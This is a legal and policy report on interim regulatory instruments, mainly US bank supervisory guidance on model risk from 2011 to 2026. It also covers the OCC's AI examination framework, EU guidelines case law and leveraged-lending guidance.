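# Interim Supervisory Instruments for Fast-Moving AI Risk: Guidance, Letters, Emergency Orders and Handbooks Used Before Legislation

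## What interim supervisory instruments are and how they bind

Interim supervisory instruments are measures that regulators use to govern a risk before a statute or full regulation covers it. Only some of them are legally binding. A data protection authority may order a company to stop processing personal data within days. A banking supervisor may write to its banks about the computer models they rely on, or publish a handbook for the staff who inspect them. Regulators in finance, telecoms and data protection used such instruments long before they had to consider AI, so there has been time to see how many of the older cases turned out.

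Regulators usually turn to interim instruments because a technology is changing faster than the law can, and with AI the gap is large. *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* (Brookings, 2020) describes AI as changing by the month, while Congress took years to legislate and an agency often needed more than a year to finalize a proposed rule. In Europe, an expert group set up by the European Commission published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in 2019, but the EU did not pass its AI Act until 2024. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces several of the Act's duties back to those guidelines.

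Britain chose not to legislate at that point and gave existing regulators, including those for finance, energy and communications, until the end of April 2024 to set out their own approaches to AI. The law firm HSF Kramer warned that under this approach, a company that answers to two regulators may be unable to satisfy both. Much of what regulators produce in such periods is soft law, meaning norms that are intended to change conduct but that courts cannot enforce directly.

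### Four kinds of instrument

The speeds below are typical ones. The law seldom fixes them.

| Instrument | Who issues it | How fast | To whom | What follows if a firm ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance note | A regulator, or a body that coordinates regulators | Weeks to months, longer with consultation | Everyone in the field | Nothing directly; the firm must still meet the underlying law in some other way |
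| Supervisory letter | A supervisor with power to examine firms | Days to weeks | The firms it oversees | Examiners may raise the matter; a penalty needs a legal ground outside the letter |
| Emergency order | An authority with a statutory power to act urgently | Hours to days | Named parties | The breach is itself unlawful and can lead to fines or a court injunction |
| Handbook | A supervisor, sometimes with industry | Months to years, with revisions in parts | Examiners, firms or both | As with guidance, though examiners may work through it point by point |

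Whether a document is binding depends on the legal power behind it, so its title can mislead. For example, the Handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority contains both binding rules and non-binding guidance, and the regulator marks each provision with a letter to show which it is.

The emergency order differs most from the other instruments, and American banking law has a clear example. Under a statute that two bank regulators summarise in the Federal Register (2026), a regulator may issue a temporary cease-and-desist order when an unsafe practice is likely to make a bank insolvent, drain its assets or harm its depositors before ordinary proceedings can finish. The bank must obey while those proceedings run. It has ten days to ask a federal court to suspend the order, whereas with guidance the regulator has to bring a case and base it on something other than the guidance.

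### Why firms follow documents that have no legal force

Banks are the clearest example of how a document without legal force changes conduct, because government examiners inspect them regularly. When examiners find a weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written demand that management fix it. A bank that does not respond risks a worse rating and, eventually, formal action.

How far examiners may rely on guidance when they write these demands has been disputed for years. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) bars the central bank from criticising a bank for a "violation" of guidance or bringing enforcement action on that basis. Its examiners may still cite guidance as an example of sound practice. One public commenter on the proposal doubted that people could distinguish citing an example from criticising a violation in practice. The Federal Reserve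 disagreed, but it also refused to promise that a bank that follows the examples will escape criticism. An examiner may therefore cite guidance to a bank whether or not the bank has followed it.

The other two main federal bank regulators have since gone further. These are the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Under their joint rule, which took effect on 2 November 2026, examiners may issue such a demand only for an actual breach of banking law or for an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, or could reasonably be expected to harm them or the deposit insurance fund (OCC, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention*, 2026). Anything less becomes a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to disregard. According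 to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance.

Opponents of the change wanted examiners free to object early because, they argued, the 2008 financial crisis had shown regulations failing to keep pace with banks' products. The two agencies replied that examiners can still voice concerns as observations. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap the new limits because they could obstruct the oversight that AI-enabled risks call for. The agencies' reply is weakest for such risks, because a flaw in how a bank controls an AI system may not show up as expected financial harm until late, and until then an examiner can only make suggestions.

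Guidance also influences firms through licences and approvals. A bank that wants to expand needs the Federal Reserve's permission, and under a 2014 supervisory letter the bank's record of supervisory criticisms can count in the decision. When the Federal Reserve consulted on its 2021 rule, a commenter asked it to stop using the letter against banks with less than satisfactory records. The Federal Reserve replied that the letter is not binding and that it judges each application on the factors in the statute. That is legally correct, but a bank planning a merger still has good reason to take the letter into account.

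Guidance can also matter in later enforcement. American bank regulators can act against an "unsafe or unsound practice", with sanctions ranging from cease-and-desist orders and daily fines to the loss of deposit insurance. Such a practice must, among other things, depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. Published guidance is an obvious source of those standards, but the regulator must also prove harm or a risk of harm.

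Courts use guidance as evidence when they decide whether someone took reasonable care. By statute, a driver who breaks an advisory provision of Britain's Highway Code does not commit an offence by that alone, but either side in a lawsuit may rely on the breach as evidence about liability. American judges often let juries hear an agency's recommendations as evidence too, though the recommendations do not settle the question.

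These pressures vary by sector and are strong where a supervisor visits regularly and controls something the firm needs. An AI developer that no agency examines or licenses mainly faces the last two. Researchers have had to use interviews to study how binding firms find guidance in practice.

### Rules, guidance and good cause in the United States

The US distinction between binding rules and guidance comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make decisions. An agency with authority from Congress can make rules that bind the public much as a statute does. To make one, it must normally publish a proposal, take and consider written comments, explain the final rule and wait thirty days before the rule takes effect.

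Guidance is exempt from notice and comment, mostly under two exceptions that the Congressional Research Service describes in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). In an interpretive rule, an agency explains how it reads a statute or an existing regulation. In a general statement of policy, it explains how it plans to use its discretion. The Federal Reserve classifies bank supervisory guidance as a general statement of policy. Neither type has the force of law. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, has nonetheless recommended policy statements over binding rules when conditions are uncertain, because policy statements are easier to revise.

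An agency that needs a binding rule quickly can also skip the proposal and comments under the APA if it finds "good cause", meaning that the usual steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency must publish that finding with its reasons. Agencies commonly use this exception to issue an interim final rule, which binds from publication. They take public comments afterwards and typically announce that they will answer them in a later final version.

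*Federal Rulemaking* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, covers 116 major interim final rules that agencies issued without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of them. In those 82, they cited the public interest 75 times and impracticability 53 times, often both together. For most of the other rules, agencies relied on a different exception or on a statute that let them skip the proposal, such as the 2020 pandemic relief law.

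Courts read the exception narrowly. In one case collected by the Congressional Research Service, a federal appeals court let the aviation regulator skip comments on helicopter safety rules after seven fatal accidents in nine months. In another, a court rejected the energy regulator's claim that announcing stricter permits in advance would set off a rush of harmful building projects, because the regulator had no evidence that developers would or could behave that way. Judges look for a specific harm documented in the agency's record, and they hold an agency's own delay against it. It is not enough that a rule is temporary. An agency that relied on the general pace of AI progress would probably lose, while one that could document a particular kind of attack already under way would have a much better chance.

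When a court rejects an agency's finding of good cause, it usually strikes the rule down. But the agency can protect itself by taking comments after it issues the rule. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an interim final rule followed by comments and a final rule was close enough to the ordinary process that any procedural error was harmless. Challenges to the interim rule may also become moot once the final rule replaces it.

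Guidance is harder to challenge, because a court may never rule on whether it is lawful. The APA allows suits over "final agency action", and in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) the Supreme Court set two conditions for finality. The agency must have completed its decision-making, and the action must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. Published guidance usually meets only the first condition.

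Some courts have treated documents as binding rules even though the agency called them guidance. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed a guidance document on emissions monitoring because Environmental Protection Agency officials were treating it as binding in the field. The judges gave no weight to the standard disclaimer at the end, and they struck the document down because the agency should have put it through notice and comment. An agency that treats its guidance as optional will therefore seldom lose a suit over it, but insisting on compliance helps challengers argue that the document is final and that it needed public comment.

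### FBF v ACPR and guidelines in the European Union

Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists the legal acts that EU institutions can adopt. Regulations, directives and decisions are binding, while recommendations and opinions are not. The list does not include guidelines, although EU bodies issue them often.

The leading case on their status arose from guidelines on how banks design, test and sell products to consumers. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors, issued them in March 2016. In September 2017 the French supervisor, the ACPR, announced that it complied with the guidelines and that they applied to the institutions it oversees. The French Banking Federation (FBF) asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul that notice, arguing that the EBA had no power to issue the guidelines.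 The court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in July 2021.

In *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021), the CJEU held that nobody can bring an action for annulment against European Banking Authority (EBA) guidelines of this kind, though it left another route to review open. An action for annulment lies only against measures intended to have binding legal effects, and the court looked at the substance of the guidelines to decide whether they qualified. Their wording was mostly non-mandatory, and national supervisors had two months to declare whether they would comply and could decline if they gave reasons. The court concluded that the legislature had given the EBA a power "to exhort and to persuade".

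A national court that doubts whether guidelines are valid can ask the CJEU to rule on them through the preliminary reference procedure of Article 267. EU law does not require the party who raises the doubt to show that the guidelines concern it directly and individually, a condition that defeats many private annulment actions. The CJEU's review is strict, because it reasoned that letting the EBA issue guidelines on anything would upset the division of powers among EU institutions. Guidelines must therefore fall within the legislation that the EBA exists to help apply. The CJEU found that the contested guidelines did, so the federation lost on that point. The court also held that national judges must take EBA guidelines into consideration when deciding disputes, especially where the guidelines supplement binding law.

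The case note *Case C-911/19 Fédération Bancaire Française* criticises the reasoning as ambiguous because the court reviewed the guidelines despite holding that they had no binding effects, which would normally rule out review. The route also has a practical weakness, since it depends on a national judge who is willing to refer. Quelhas recounts in *The Hazards of ESAs Guidelines* that the federation's second challenge to EBA guidelines at the Conseil d'État did not lead to a reference. Even a successful referral is slow. The 2021 ruling came more than five years after the guidelines, and banks had to decide what to do about them long before that.

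### Entrenchment, challenge and codification

Some interim instruments lapse, and regulators withdraw (rescind) others. The outcomes that matter most for later law are entrenchment, challenge and codification.

Entrenchment means that a stopgap outlasts the conditions that justified it, through renewal, habit or the difficulty of changing it. Age alone is poor evidence of this, since the risk may have lasted just as long. Better evidence would be a regulator extending an expiry date without a fresh finding of urgency, or keeping the text after the technology it describes has gone out of use. Counting the interim final rules that were never finalised can overstate entrenchment. GAO found that agencies never followed 64 of the 116 with a final rule, but 30 of the 116 implemented a pandemic loan programme that has since closed. A rule that nobody replaced because its programme ended is not entrenched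 in any useful sense. One bill before Congress in 2023–2024 would have addressed entrenchment directly by making most interim final rules expire after 180 days unless the agency had begun the ordinary rulemaking process.

A challenge is an attempt to overturn the instrument in court or in the legislature. A filed lawsuit counts, as does a motion to disapprove under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel agency rules. Complaints in a consultation do not count. How a challenge ends also matters, since a court that dismisses a case because the guidance is not final has not decided whether the guidance is lawful. The French banks, however, lost on the substance, after the CJEU had examined the EBA's powers.

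Codification means putting the content of a stopgap into a statute or a binding rule. The strongest evidence of it is shared wording, or a statement by the lawmakers that they were adopting the earlier text. The Federal Reserve's 2021 rule meets both tests, because the Fed attached an amended version of a 2018 interagency statement and said it was codifying that statement. Pasqua's account of the AI Act is weaker evidence. Transparency and accountability are general enough that legislators could have reached them without the 2019 guidelines, so a thematic match needs support from drafting records. Sometimes the wording survives but its effect changes. The OCC and FDIC took the phrase about standards of prudent operation from a regulator's 1966 testimony to Congress. In that version, it was enough that a practice might lead to abnormal risk or loss. The 2026 rule requires that material harm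 be likely or have already happened.

One instrument can fit more than one of these descriptions, and one outcome can lead to another. A lawsuit against an interim final rule gives the agency a reason to take comments and issue a final version, which may end the suit and make the interim rule's content permanent. A long-standing letter may become entrenched because no firm can challenge it in court, and legislators may later use its text in a statute.

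## US bank guidance on model risk, 2011 to 2026

On 4 April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC sent banks a supervisory letter about the mathematical models that banks use to approve loans, value investments and calculate how much capital they need. The Fed issued it as SR 11-7 and the OCC as Bulletin 2011-12. It stayed in force for fifteen years. The FDIC adopted it too, and it came to cover machine learning, although Congress never passed a law on the subject. In April 2026 the three regulators replaced it with shorter guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI.

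### What the regulators asked for in 2011

Earlier guidance had been narrower. An OCC bulletin from 2000, for example, dealt mainly with validation, which means checking that a model performs as intended. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* blames part of the losses in the 2008 financial crisis on models that underestimated how badly investments would fall together, and on banks that had nobody independent to question the models.

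The full text attached to the letter, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". A method that relies wholly on expert judgement counts if its output is quantitative. More qualitative methods fall outside the definition, but the regulators wanted banks to control those rigorously too.

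Under this guidance, model risk has two sources. A model may contain errors, or people may use a sound model for an unsuitable purpose, such as a new product or a changed market. The regulators' main remedy was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed and objective people who can get a model changed. They thought effective challenge depended on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on the model's launch, and has no influence if managers can ignore even good analysis.

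In practice, the regulators expected a bank to do the following:

- **Validate independently.** People who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in the verdict would generally do the validation. They would examine the design, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with what actually happened. If they found serious faults, the bank was not to use the model, or only under tight limits, until it had fixed them.
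- **Keep reviewing.** The bank would review each model at least once a year and validate material changes.
- **Keep an inventory.** It would list every model in use, in development or recently retired, with its purpose, any restrictions, the people responsible and the dates of validation.
- **Hold bought models to the same principles.** Where a vendor kept its code secret, the bank could vary the inputs and watch how the outputs changed, or compare the results with those of another model.

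The bank's internal auditors would then check whether the whole system worked.

### How the guidance spread and hardened

The FDIC adopted the guidance in June 2017 with technical changes, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC added a booklet on model risk to the Comptroller's Handbook, its manual for examiners. In April 2021 the agencies issued a request for information and a statement on how the guidance applied to banks' systems for detecting money laundering. The statement covered duplicate testing and how quickly banks could update these systems, among other topics. Banking Exchange reported at the time that the regulators wanted to learn how banks interpreted the guidance and did not mean to change policy. The need for the statement suggests that banks were already reading the original guidance strictly.

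Lawyers for banks describe the same pattern. Davis Polk's *Key changes under the federal banking agencies' revised model risk management guidance* (2026) maintains that examiners long treated the 2011 text as though it had the force of law. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks spent heavily on regular validation and documentation, and industry feedback and OCC commentary indicated that people were applying the guidance more prescriptively than regulators intended, especially at small community banks. Both firms advise banks, so they have a professional interest in this account, but the OCC has confirmed part of it. In 2011 the regulators asked for a yearly review, which could just confirm that earlier validation was still good enough. In 2025 the OCC clarified for community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate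 models every year.

The 2011 guidance covered machine learning without amendment. A program that learns from past loans to estimate whether an applicant will default is a statistical method that turns data into numerical estimates, so it met the guidance's definition of a model. Large language models fit less well because their output is mostly text. According to the American Banker article, applying the guidance rigidly to them created legal uncertainty that slowed careful projects.

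The guidance faced one formal challenge to its status, in April 2019, when Senator Thom Tillis asked GAO whether SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Fed replied that its letters are not binding. In *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), GAO agreed that the letter was non-binding but concluded that it was still a rule, because Congress had meant the Act to cover guidance documents. GAO also found that the letter had a substantial impact on banks, since it could lead them to change their internal operations. The Fed should therefore have sent the letter to both houses of Congress before it took effect, but had not.

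GAO decided only that Congress was entitled to review SR 11-7, though the American Banker article takes this decision to mean that the letter carried full supervisory force whatever its label. The decision changed little, since the letter stayed in force for another six and a half years. No bank appears to have challenged the letter in court, where the requirement of final agency action would have been a serious obstacle.

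### The April 2026 replacement

The agencies issued the new guidance on 17 April 2026. The Fed's version is SR 26-2 and the OCC's is Bulletin 2026-13. They also rescinded the 2021 money-laundering statement, and the OCC withdrew its handbook booklet and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of its effort to reduce unnecessary burden and have examiners concentrate on risk. The main differences from the 2011 text are these:

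| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is meant for | All banks under the Fed or OCC, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that applies theory to turn data into estimates | Only complex methods; simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no theory behind them are out |
| Independent validation | Generally by people with no role in building or using the model | Rigour matters more than where the reviewers sit in the organisation |
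| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how the bank uses it |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Left out |
| A bank that does not comply | All banks "should confirm that their practices conform" | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

According to Orrick, the agencies had previously considered the guidance most relevant to banks with more than $1 billion in assets. The great majority of American banks have less than $30 billion, though the agencies say the new guidance may still matter to a smaller bank that depends heavily on models.

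Much of the 2011 guidance survives in a weaker form. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, inventories and the validation of vendors' products, but it mostly describes "sound practice" where the earlier text told banks what they "should" do. A bank can also decide that a model is immaterial, based on the model's purpose and its effect on the business, and then do little more than list it and monitor its performance.

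The document's promise of no supervisory criticism repeats a limit from the agencies' 2021 rules on guidance. The agencies can still act when poor model management leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice.

In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI, including conventional machine learning, remains covered. The same footnote contains almost the only "should" in the new text, which is that a bank's own risk management should guide the controls it chooses for tools outside the guidance.

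The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), published by the consulting firm CRA on 9 July, still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

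The 2011 guidance was only partly entrenched. It outlasted the modelling methods it was written for, and practice under it became stricter than its wording. But Congress never codified it, and the agencies could withdraw it in a day, without a statute or a public consultation. They replaced it with guidance that carries less authority.

### What filled the gap

Examiners kept asking about AI. Three weeks after the exclusion, the OCC warned in its twice-yearly risk report that AI was "significantly transforming" the cyber threats to banks, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026). By June, the OCC and the Fed were using routine examinations to ask banks to map their use of AI in lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked about vendors, client data and controls such as "kill switches", three people familiar with the matter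 told reporters for a story in The Daily Record (2026). Banks therefore had to answer detailed questions with no published federal standard for what counted as a good answer.

The Treasury Department had published an AI glossary and a risk management framework for financial firms in February, the first two of six planned resources, as Kuehner-Hebert (2026) reported in *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*. These documents are aids for banks and did not settle what examiners would look for.

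State regulators addressed that question in September 2026, when their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, but many of the largest banks hold national charters and answer to the OCC. The playbook covers generative AI, as PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes, and state agencies also oversee financial technology companies. State-chartered banks have a federal supervisor too, either the Fed or the FDIC, so a bank could face a state examiner with questions about its chatbot and a federal examiner whose guidance does not cover it.

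The OCC followed on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a supervisory framework for its examiners. The title uses the government's new term for artificial intelligence, which an executive order had introduced in October. The OCC disclosed that it had prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a person had reviewed and approved the content.

The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each come under two of them.

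| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting |
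| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep operating | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge |

The OCC also included an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. The main criteria are the damage a failure could do, how much agency the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on technical sophistication. By this reasoning, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting.

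Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate risk category, and the OCC does not require banks to set a separate risk appetite for it, meaning a stated amount of risk that the board will accept. The agency calls the framework a "living document" that it intends to update regularly. This is sensible after a letter that went fifteen years without revision, but the OCC has set no expiry date that would force it to review the framework.

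The framework creates neither enforceable standards nor new expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, observes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. Some of the framework's optional suggestions could become requirements in practice, as the yearly review did. For instance, the framework does not require a separate risk appetite for AI, but it mentions that a bank's board may establish one. A cautious bank may do so because it expects examiners to ask.

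### A customer-service agent that can start payments

Suppose a large national bank rents a language model from a vendor and builds a customer-service agent on it. The agent answers questions in the bank's app and can start a payment from a customer's account. A separate machine-learning program scores each payment for fraud risk.

Under the 2011 guidance, the fraud program is plainly a model. The agent is a harder case because the definition requires quantitative estimates, and the agent produces sentences and payment instructions. A bank could have argued that the agent fell outside the definition and needed only a rigorous control process. A cautious bank would have treated it as a model, listed it in its inventory, obtained test results from the vendor and had independent staff validate it before launch. Without access to the vendor's code, those staff would have had to rely heavily on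 varying the inputs. Comparing predictions with outcomes works well for a fraud score, but a conversation contains no forecast to check. Each material update by the vendor would have called for a new validation, and a vendor may update a language model often. An examiner who found that nobody independent had tested the agent could have cited the guidance as an example of sound practice.

The 2026 guidance still covers the fraud score, which the bank would probably consider material because it affects many payments. The footnote excludes the agent, so the bank chooses its own controls for it. As a result, the bank has more federal guidance on the program that estimates a payment's risk than on the program that starts the payment.

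The OCC framework brings the agent back into scope, and the agent's power to start payments would raise its risk classification. Before launch, the bank may document the agent's purpose, the data and systems it can reach, the actions it may take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may then consider how easily it could reverse a wrong payment and how much the error would hurt the customer.

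The bank would then choose between two forms of human oversight. With a human "in the loop", an employee approves each payment before it goes out. With a human "on the loop", employees watch the payments and have the authority and practical ability to step in. Approving each payment is safer but may be impossible at high volume, and the OCC lists volume among the factors to weigh. The framework also treats the agent's permissions as part of the attack surface, so a limit on the size or destination of payments would be an obvious control. Monitoring would have to catch rare, costly errors as well as track average performance, and the bank would need a tested way to suspend the agent while still serving customers.

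If the bank did none of this, the examiner could not fault it for ignoring the framework. To formally demand a fix under the new OCC and FDIC test, the examiner would have to show a legal breach or material financial harm, actual or expected. A few misdirected payments would have little effect on the finances of a bank this size. A flaw that let criminals take over the agent and empty thousands of accounts might meet the test, but the examiner would have to make that case before any such theft happened. If the test was not met, the examiner could only offer an observation.

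### Whether the regulators should have left AI out

The agencies' stated reason was that the technology is new and changes fast. Stanley (2026) reads this as a signal that definitive guidance is impractical for now, but insists that banks must still deal with the risks (*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*). The American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group, welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure AI operates safely (*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter regulation of low-risk uses, according to Campbell (*Bowman*, 2026).

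The history of the 2011 letter is another argument for leaving AI out. Banks built a compliance programme around guidance written for statistical models, then applied it to language models, whose behaviour its tests did not suit well. If the agencies had written detailed rules for AI agents in April 2026, banks might have built a similar programme on assumptions that would soon be wrong.

The American Banker article accepts that the old framework did not fit, but criticizes the agencies for removing it without a replacement when examiners would keep asking what independent challenge a bank's AI receives. The reports of examiners' questions in June support this. The article also argues that agents raise a problem the 2011 guidance did not address. The guidance was designed for individual models, each with an owner and a validator, whereas agents work in networks where one agent's output is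 the next one's input, so errors spread.

That contrast is somewhat overdrawn, because in both 2011 and 2026 the regulators told banks to consider how models interact and depend on one another. But a bank can only do this for systems it keeps track of, and the 2026 text does not call for an inventory of agents. The article cites a finding by Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of downstream decisions within four hours. Galileo sells tools for evaluating AI, so its result is weak evidence of what would happen in a bank with payment limits and human checks. A Deloitte report that the article also cites is more useful to supervisors. It found that close to three-quarters of companies in general, not only banks, planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them.

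On balance, the critics have the better case about the gap, mainly because the OCC produced a framework for generative AI within seven months. The technology was no less novel in November than in April, and the OCC dealt with the pace of change by promising regular updates. Regulators usually choose guidance over a binding rule because it is easier to revise, so rapid change is a poor reason to issue no guidance at all. The OCC framework fills only part of the gap, because it is written for the OCC's own examiners, and the Fed and the FDIC do not appear to have published an equivalent for the banks they supervise.

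The wider dispute is over how examiners can use any guidance. On 23 October 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked regulators to drop the limits on both issuing and escalating criticism, Law360 reported. The OCC and FDIC rule still took effect ten days later. Supporters of the limits can point to the 2011 letter, which examiners enforced more strictly than intended. The new standard would have prevented much of that, but it also removes examiners' power to insist on early repairs to systems like the payment agent.

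## US guidance on leveraged loans and crypto custody, 2013 to 2025

GAO's 2019 finding that the bank model-risk letter was a "rule" changed little. Similar findings about two other instruments had more effect, although no court ruled on either. One was 2013 guidance from the three federal bank regulators to banks on lending to heavily indebted companies, which two of the three withdrew in December 2025. The other was a 2022 accounting bulletin on cryptocurrency that companies hold for customers, issued by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. The SEC withdrew it in January 2025.

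### How Congress can cancel guidance

Congress passed the Congressional Review Act in 1996 to strengthen its oversight of agency rules. The process has five steps:

1. An agency issues a rule. The Act borrows its definition from the APA, which covers agency statements of future effect that "implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy". It exempts rules aimed at particular parties, rules on agency management or staff, and procedural rules that do not substantially affect outsiders.
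2. The agency sends the rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO. The rule cannot lawfully take effect before then.
3. For about 60 days on which Congress is sitting, members can introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. In the Senate, 30 senators can pull the resolution out of committee and opponents cannot filibuster it, so a simple majority is enough.
4. The president signs or vetoes the resolution. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.
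5. If the resolution becomes law, the rule is void, and the agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

Agencies often do not submit guidance to Congress because they do not regard it as a rule. Lawsuits over this seldom succeed, since the Congressional Review Act bars judicial review and most courts apply that bar to a failure to submit. But a member of Congress can ask GAO for its opinion. The Act does not give GAO the power to decide whether a document is a rule, but by Senate practice the 60 days start when the Congressional Record publishes a GAO opinion that it is one. Congress can therefore vote on guidance years after an agency issued it without submitting it.

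Before 2017, few people had noticed how much guidance this exposed. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *GAO Determines Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance Is a Rule* (2017), GAO had found only seven earlier documents to be rules, and agencies had rarely sent supervisory guidance to Congress.

### Debt at six times earnings

A leveraged loan is a large loan to a company that has, or will have after borrowing, a lot of debt relative to its earnings, often to pay for a takeover. Banks typically arrange the loan and sell much of it to other investors. In *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (Federal Register, 2013), the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC said they were replacing their 2001 guidance because the market had grown rapidly, loan agreements gave lenders less protection, and some banks had been left with large commitments when investors stopped buying.

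The agencies measured debt against EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), a rough guide to the cash available for paying debts. They listed total debt above four times EBITDA as one common sign of a leveraged loan, and wrote that debt above six times EBITDA "raises concerns for most industries". When they rated loans, supervisors commonly looked for evidence that the borrower could repay all its senior secured debt, or at least half its total debt, within five to seven years.

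Suppose a company with $100 million of EBITDA wants to carry $650 million of debt, or 6.5 times its EBITDA. To pass the second repayment test, it would have to repay $325 million in five to seven years, about $46–65 million a year, on top of interest. If its forecasts did not support that, examiners could rate the loan as troubled from the start. A bank risked criticism for such a loan even if it planned to sell all of it, according to White & Case's *Migration of corporate lending from banks to private credit*.

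The agencies wrote that the guidance was "not a rulemaking action" but also described its contents as their "minimum expectations". Banks had objected during the 2012 consultation, when some of the 16 comment letters complained that parts of the proposal looked like a "bright line". The agencies replied that the repayment measure was only a general guide. White & Case cites reports, raised by a congressman at a 2018 hearing, that examiners still told banks to treat the guidance as binding and issued matters requiring attention when banks departed from it.

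### Whether banks complied and where the loans went

Banks changed little at first. Calem, Correa and Lee (2017), in *Prudential policies and their impact on credit in the United States*, used regulators' records of large shared loans to separate the effect of the 2013 guidance from that of the "frequently asked questions" the agencies published in November 2014. Regulated banks' share of new term loans to riskier borrowers fell notably only after the 2014 document.

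Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found the same delay. Banks had the main text of the guidance for about twenty months before the agencies' clarifications made them act on it. The paper also found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks. This supports the view that supervision caused the change, because a general fall in demand for risky loans should have affected other lenders too.

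Much of the lending moved to non-banks, which the guidance did not cover. Studies agree on this shift, but the evidence on whether non-banks lent more carelessly than banks is mixed. Kim and colleagues did not find that non-banks lent on laxer terms. A later study in the Journal of Banking & Finance, summarised in PYMNTS's *OCC Rule Shift Raises Leveraged Lending Risk for Banks and Nonbanks*, found that non-bank lenders used fewer covenants (conditions that protect the lender), and that their borrowers spent more on acquisitions soon after taking out the loan and became riskier.

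Kim and colleagues also found that non-banks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund this lending. Some of the risk that regulators had discouraged may therefore have returned to the banks indirectly. This link still worries regulators. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston reported in 2026 that bank lending to private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, had grown over the past decade (Volkova, 2026, *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit*). In April 2026 the Fed asked major banks for details of their exposure to private credit firms (Johnson, Lim and colleagues, 2026, *Fed seeks details on U.S. banks’ exposure to private credit firms*).

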